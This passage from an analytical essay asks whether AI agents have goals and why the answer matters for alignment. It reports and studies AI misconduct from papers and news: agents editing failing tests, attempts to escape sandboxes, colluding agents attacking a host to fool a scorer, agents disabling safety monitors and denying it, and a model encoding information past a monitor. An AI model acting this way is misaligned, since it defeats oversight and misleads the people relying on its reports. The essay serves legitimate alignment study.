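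The objection that a goal came from someone else is the least serious, since employees' goals often come from someone else too. An agent can also have tendencies that nobody requested, such as GPT-OSS-20B's attraction to useless keys. But the prompt makes an agent's goals unusually easy to replace, so we should be careful about assuming that a goal will last.

*Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière, 2025) raises a third complication. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these norms can conflict. A person can notice the conflict, decide which norm matters more in that case, and act on the decision. Millière argues that the usual training doesn't give models this ability. It strengthens particular responses to particular kinds of prompt, so in an unfamiliar case the wording may determine which norm the model follows. Having models reason in writing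 before they answer doesn't fully solve the problem, because they sometimes note a concern and then ignore it. Millière sees promise in training models to reason explicitly about safety rules.

The models in that paper date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better. In any case, shallow dispositions don't show that a model has no goals. Millière compares them to the rules of thumb that people follow without deliberating, and people who rely on such rules still want things. The paper frames alignment in terms of behaviour to avoid taking a position on what it would mean for an AI system to have values. The argument does give us reason to be less confident about which aim a model will act on when two conflict.

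The second complication no longer applies to many agents. Millière already described language agents as adding persistent memory to a model, and people now use personal agents that keep notes and work for the same user for weeks. When a new session begins, the software adds some of these notes to the prompt or lets the agent search them. The agent can then continue an unfinished project and avoid repeating an earlier mistake. Someone with severe amnesia could write a novel in much the same way, by reading yesterday's notes every morning.

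With this kind of memory, the weights usually stay the same, and the agent loses any plan it didn't write down. Anyone who can edit the notes can give it a new project or a false past. Memory can also make an agent less stable, because a note from one strange conversation may influence every later one. So the complaint that nothing accumulates between sessions doesn't apply to an agent with persistent memory, but what it accumulates may not be coherent.

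We can work out what a goal belongs to by replacing or removing one part of the system and seeing whether the goal remains. Suppose a coding agent has spent a month rebuilding a calendar program, and also tends to change tests that it can't pass. If its owner keeps the notes but replaces the network, the new network will probably continue the calendar project, and it may leave the tests alone. If the owner keeps the network but deletes the notes, the agent will lose the project but probably still change tests on its next job. The project therefore belongs to the agent with its memory, and the habit of changing tests belongs to the network.

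## What the answer changes for alignment

A company whose coding agent keeps changing tests that it can't pass will want to stop this. Its engineers might ask why it matters whether the agent has a goal, since the faulty software reaches customers either way. The same question applies more broadly to alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend.

### The argument that nothing changes

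Harm depends on what a system does, and a system that only acts as if it had a goal does the same things as one that has it. People who work on alignment can therefore leave it to philosophers to decide whether a system really has goals.

This argument seems right for perfect duplicates, such as a trained agent and a file of random numbers that happens to match its weights. It also works for many ordinary problems. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* discusses chatbots that flatter vulnerable users and may strengthen their delusions. Developers can measure how often a chatbot flatters users in this way and train it to do so less, without deciding whether it means to mislead anyone.

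A company has to decide whether to release an agent from a limited record, and different attributions can fit that record but lead to different predictions about later behaviour. Suppose the agent changed the tests in 12 of its first 200 jobs. One engineer thinks it takes "make the tests pass" as permission to edit them, and another thinks it is trying to get the checker's approval. Both explanations fit the 12 cases. If the company then adds an instruction not to touch the tests, the cheating should mostly stop if the first engineer is right, but if the second is right, the agent may find another way to satisfy the checker, such as writing code that works only on the sample inputs.

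This reply holds even if there is no deep fact about the agent's mind, because an agent that acts as if it misunderstood an instruction will eventually behave differently from one that acts as if it wanted approval. So the original argument shows at most that engineers can ignore the word "really" when someone asks what an agent really wants. They still have to work out which goal, if any, best predicts what it will do next.

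### Repairing a tool or correcting a goal

A system can fail at the job people gave it while successfully pursuing a goal of its own, so the same agent may be both a malfunctioning tool and a goal-seeker. But the two descriptions suggest different work:

| | If it is a malfunctioning tool | If it pursues a goal it learned |
|---|---|---|
| What to find out | Which inputs or instructions set off the fault | Which outcome the system learned to pursue, which may not be the one its reward was for |
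| How to test it | On a fair sample of the jobs it is for | On jobs where the intended goal and its rivals lead to different actions |
| What to change | The specification, the instructions or the faulty part | The training, so that pursuing the wrong goal stops paying off |
| What to expect after blocking the bad behaviour | The behaviour stops, though the job may fail | The system may look for another route |
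| What good results show | Similar jobs will probably go well | Less, if the system can tell that it is in a test |

What the agent knows is often a good clue to which column applies. If it doesn't know that users object to its shortcut, telling it may be enough. In its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, attributed the cheating it had found in its own tests to misalignment because the systems knew that it went against users' intentions and cheated anyway. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) likewise grades incidents partly by how far an agent "knowingly" went beyond what the user wanted.

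The last row of the table can make a large difference. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 test jobs without misbehaving. If it misbehaves at random with probability *p*, in tests and real use alike, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.3 percent, so the company can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. Now suppose the agent recognises 90 percent of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only about 100 of the jobs were informative, and the company can rule out only rates above about 3 percent. If the agent recognises every test, the company can't rule out any rate of misbehaviour in real use.

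Some evidence suggests that models can recognise tests. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, who had most likely written various prompts. It often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer for prompts from an honesty test, but rarely for prompts from real applications. However, a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. OpenAI found that, over some of its reinforcement learning, models increasingly reasoned about how a task was graded or overseen, which it calls metagaming. It notes that this reasoning is not harmful in itself and that it can be hard to tell whether a model cares about the grading for its own sake or as a means to something else. These findings are a good reason to make tests realistic, but they don't show that a model that passes is only pretending.

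### Goals that serve other goals

If a system pursues a goal, we can also expect it to pursue things that would help it reach that goal. We wouldn't expect this of a system without goals, such as a broken calculator. An agent that wants to finish a calendar program has a reason to get more computing time and to stop anyone from switching it off. Researchers call these instrumental goals. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) lists self-preservation, self-improvement and power-seeking as instrumental goals that agents with very different final goals might share.

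Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that we should expect instrumental goals even from systems whose ends all come from people. Aristotle thought that an oak tree has ends of its own, such as growing and reproducing, while a bed gets its end from the people who make and use it. Fourie classes AI systems with artifacts like the bed. But once an artifact has an end, other things become necessary for that end, as bricks and beams are necessary for a house. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity. Similarly, if developers reward an agent for planning far ahead and then put it where resources are scarce, it may have to acquire resources to succeed, even though nobody told it to.

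Fourie thinks other instrumental behaviour arises by accident, when training, a user's request and the system's surroundings combine in a way nobody foresaw. Fourie concludes that in both cases engineers can't remove instrumental goals as they would a bug, so they have to manage them. Developers should choose a system's ends, limits and surroundings so that its instrumental behaviour stays acceptable, for example by making it plan less far ahead.

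This argument gives engineers a reason to expect instrumental behaviour without first deciding whether AI systems have goals of their own. But "necessary" is too strong for many cases. An agent without enough computing time could finish late or tell its user that it can't finish, depending on what it has learned. The contrast between managing and eliminating is also less sharp than Fourie suggests. If an agent seeks resources only because it plans months ahead, making it plan one hour ahead might eliminate the behaviour in that agent.

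OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) supports the point about planning horizons. It reports that a model trained for very long tasks had more opportunities to take unwanted actions because it was more persistent. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment they worked in. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI paused access, built tests from the failures it had seen, and began monitoring whole runs before restoring limited access.

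Conflicting instructions are a simpler explanation for one of OpenAI's examples. The company had told the model to post its results only on an internal chat service, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them to a public website, and the model did that. Clearer instructions might be enough to prevent a repeat. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the wider pattern as instrumental convergence, the tendency of different goals to lead to the same means. That seems the better explanation for the attempts to get around the sandbox. If a model treats limits as obstacles to its task, a clearer rule about where to post results won't change that.

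### Why deception depends on goals and beliefs

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a November 2025 paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. Anyone who calls an AI system's report deceptive in this sense therefore attributes a goal to the system, as well as beliefs about its audience.

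The paper adapts a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened, and a dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet because whining has led to games in the garden. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A dog that keeps whining in the same way when its owner is plainly sceptical has probably learned a routine, whereas a poker player would stop bluffing an opponent who had seen the cards.

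Developers can measure a routine such as flattery and train a model out of it. But a model that deceives strategically and knows about the measurement might try to defeat it, so a better score could mean only that the model has become better at hiding its deception.

It is often hard to tell whether a model planned its behaviour or picked up a habit. In one experiment, a model learned to summarise loan applications. Its reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which got the information past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal what it was doing, or it may have picked up a habit of describing some nationalities harshly. The DeepMind researchers guess that it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but they think it would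 take further investigation to find out.

The underlying problem, as with a chatbot that contradicts itself, is that we may be unsure of both what the model wants and what it believes. Suppose a coding agent reports that all the tests pass when one of them fails. Any of these would explain the report:

- It wants to report honestly and mistakenly believes that the tests pass.
- It wants approval and knows that one of them fails.
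- It thinks it is taking part in a fictional exercise and that nobody will rely on its answer.

The last possibility is a serious problem for honesty tests. In one test, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely told the President that everything was secure, which the test counts as dishonest. But it also described its character's rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story.

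Researchers can make progress by changing what the model has reason to believe and seeing whether its actions change. A model's written reasoning can also help, and the paper treats a clear statement of intent to deceive as good evidence for 2025 models. But a deception detector developed using only models that write down such intentions may not catch a model that leaves them out of its written reasoning.

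### Reading too much into scheming

Researchers say an AI system is scheming when it covertly pursues a goal its developers don't share. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming to 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. They think the ape researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and were too ready to see human abilities in their animals. The psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that many of Nim's signs imitated what his teachers had just signed. Summerfield and colleagues warn that reports of scheming can have similar weaknesses, such as missing control conditions and no clear theory of what scheming is.

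The comparison with ape research fits experiments that give a model a secret goal and a dramatic story, because the model may just be playing the part. But a false negative could do much more harm here than in the ape research, where underestimating a chimpanzee put nobody in danger. It makes sense to take precautions against scheming before the evidence is conclusive, as long as people don't cite the precautions as evidence of scheming. Some researchers have started to add the missing controls. For example, Højmark and colleagues gave copies of one model opposite beliefs about what its grader wanted. By 2026 the evidence also included misconduct during ordinary work and standard tests, where no one had written a story that invited it.

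### What OpenAI's agents were after in July

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than stealing answers.

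Investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the agents most often said they joined to learn about the scorer. Others joined to look for solutions or get access to shared resources.

The agents' behavior was also evidence, apart from the reasons they stated. Many of them had concluded, often correctly, that their tasks were impossible, and they had found a way to produce the required answers without doing the tasks. But they thought the scorer would read a record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. OpenAI hadn't included this check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers. Instead, they spent days trying to get around it. This is hard to explain as a simple habit of doing whatever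 scores well, but it makes sense if they wanted to pass and had a false belief about the scorer.

The tool remedies would probably not have been enough. OpenAI told the agents which approach to use and that others would fail, and METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task and unethical. Impossible tasks contributed, so better test design would have removed one cause. But it wouldn't tell us what the same agents would do the next time an ordinary job turned out to be impossible.

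It is less clear whose success the agents were pursuing. Some risked their own chances of passing by joining experiments to get information for the others. This looks like a goal of helping the group, but many of these agents had little to lose because they thought they were already disqualified or had little time left. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which could also explain why they accepted assignments from one another.

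METR acknowledges that its investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts because they were so long, and that the model doing the analysis was also one of the models involved in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which may have made that agent's reasons sound better than they were. However, Greenblatt reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, since they were trying to disguise their work from the automatic scorer.

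Researchers could test the proposed motive by repeating the situation in a sealed simulation and giving the agents a full description of the scorer. If the agents had attacked to learn about the scorer, they should now have much less reason to attack. If they attacked just as often, we should look for another motive, such as a general interest in gaining access. METR couldn't run experiments on the main model because OpenAI had withdrawn it from research use. The investigation's scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. So METR's account of what the agents were trying to achieve that week is well supported, but it is only a starting point for predicting what similar agents would do elsewhere.

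### Over-persistence or evasion in October

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two agents doing routine engineering had weakened the systems that monitor its AI models for misbehaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thought this could be "benign" over-persistence. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes the question as whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or have a particular tendency to evade monitoring. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet.

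The main evidence for overzealousness is that each agent connected what it did to an ordinary instruction. One agent's user had told it not to send messages during a search, and it eventually treated this as a reason to stop safety alerts. The other was copying a design that didn't include the monitor. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) gives details that are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Both agents had considered whether to keep the monitoring. The second had been warned never to disable the monitor, and it denied removing it when the user asked directly. OpenAI had also seen agents launch work without monitoring in several other cases.

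The false denial is the strongest evidence against a purely benign explanation, but it doesn't prove that the agent wanted to avoid monitoring. The agent could have lost track of what it had done, or lied to make the job look finished. Investigators could check whether the agent still had the information that the monitor was gone when it answered, and whether it also gives false answers about changes unrelated to safety.

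Zorz reports that OpenAI plans three kinds of test. The first is paired evaluations, which compare closely matched situations. For example, researchers could give an agent 200 jobs in which a safety monitor gets in its way and 200 in which a harmless activity log gets in its way. If the agent removed the monitor 30 times and the log 32 times, that would suggest it removes whatever is inconvenient. If it removed the log only twice, that would be good evidence of a tendency to evade monitoring. Researchers could also test OpenAI's other hypothesis, that models don't understand why monitoring matters, by explaining this to the agent.

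The second is resampling, in which researchers return to the moment before the agent acted and let it continue many times. This would show whether its choice was typical or rare. Resampling without the instruction that seemed to permit the choice would show how much the choice depended on it. The third is to probe the model's internal activity, but researchers will find it hard to interpret the results without examples they can confidently label as evasion or honest error.

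Calling agents "over-persistent" attributes a goal to them, because an agent persists only if it keeps pursuing something when it meets an obstacle. The main dispute is therefore whether the agents were pursuing only their tasks or also freedom from monitoring. *How we monitor internal coding agents* discusses an earlier OpenAI statement that the company had seen no motivations beyond the original task. That would be good news if true, but an agent can be dangerous without a further motive, because disabling a monitor that gets in the way of its task can be an instrumental goal.

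OpenAI also updated the system that reviews its coding agents' actions so that it detects and blocks attempts to disable monitoring. The argument that nothing changes is right about measures like this, which are worth having whatever explains the agents' behaviour. But if the agents had a tendency to evade monitoring, OpenAI should also expect them to look for methods that the system doesn't recognise.

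### When it matters whose goals they are

Engineers can predict a system's behavior by attributing goals to it, without deciding whether those goals are the system's own. Questions of blame, welfare and rights seem to depend more on whether the goals are its own.

On Popa's view, people set an AI system's overall goals, so they are the obvious ones to hold responsible. But a company can still be responsible if its agent develops a goal that nobody intended. If a dog bites someone, we may blame the owner for letting it loose, even though the owner didn't want it to bite. The stronger claim might mean that the agent is also at fault, but it wouldn't clear the company. There also may not be much point in blaming an agent that couldn't understand the criticism or change because of it.

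Welfare may depend more directly on whether a system has desires. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that there is a serious case that some existing AI systems have wellbeing. On one leading theory, your life goes better when you get what you want, so if language-model agents have desires, things can go better or worse for them too. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also question the common assumption that wellbeing requires consciousness.

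Some accounts of desire are so permissive that even a thermostat counts as wanting the room to be warm. If welfare depends on satisfying desires, then a broken heater makes the thermostat's life go badly, which is hard to believe. A defender of this view of welfare could say that only richer desires matter. But then being able to predict a coding agent by assuming it wants the tests to pass isn't enough to show that its welfare is at stake, even though that may be all its engineers need to know.

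Ward sets a higher bar for being a person. An AI would need agency, an understanding of other minds, and self-awareness, which includes being able to reflect on its own goals and change them as a result. Ward found the evidence about the systems of early 2025 inconclusive and knew of no tests for this kind of reflection.

Reflection would make alignment harder because a system trained to have a good goal could later reconsider it. Ward adds that controlling such a system very coercively might give it a reason to reject the goals it was trained to have. Ward also thinks that if AI systems are persons, trying to control and align them may be ethically untenable.

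This last claim seems more convincing about control than about alignment. Parents shape their children's values before the children can consent, and we don't usually think this wrongs the children, but we would object if parents kept their adult children locked in the house. By the same reasoning, training a system to care about people might be acceptable even if confining it later wasn't. But parents don't choose their children's values in order to sell the children's work, so a company that trains an AI person to enjoy serving customers would need a better defence than this comparison.

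Ward's conditions are also meant to be necessary for personhood, but may not be sufficient. Ward counts a system as an agent to the extent that describing it as having beliefs and goals is useful, so a system could meet that condition without having goals in any stronger sense. The agents that attacked Hugging Face probably met it to a considerable degree. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* also mentions one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. That agent showed some ability to evaluate an action, but self-reflection in Ward's sense would require it to ask whether passing the test was a goal worth having, and to be able to give up that goal.
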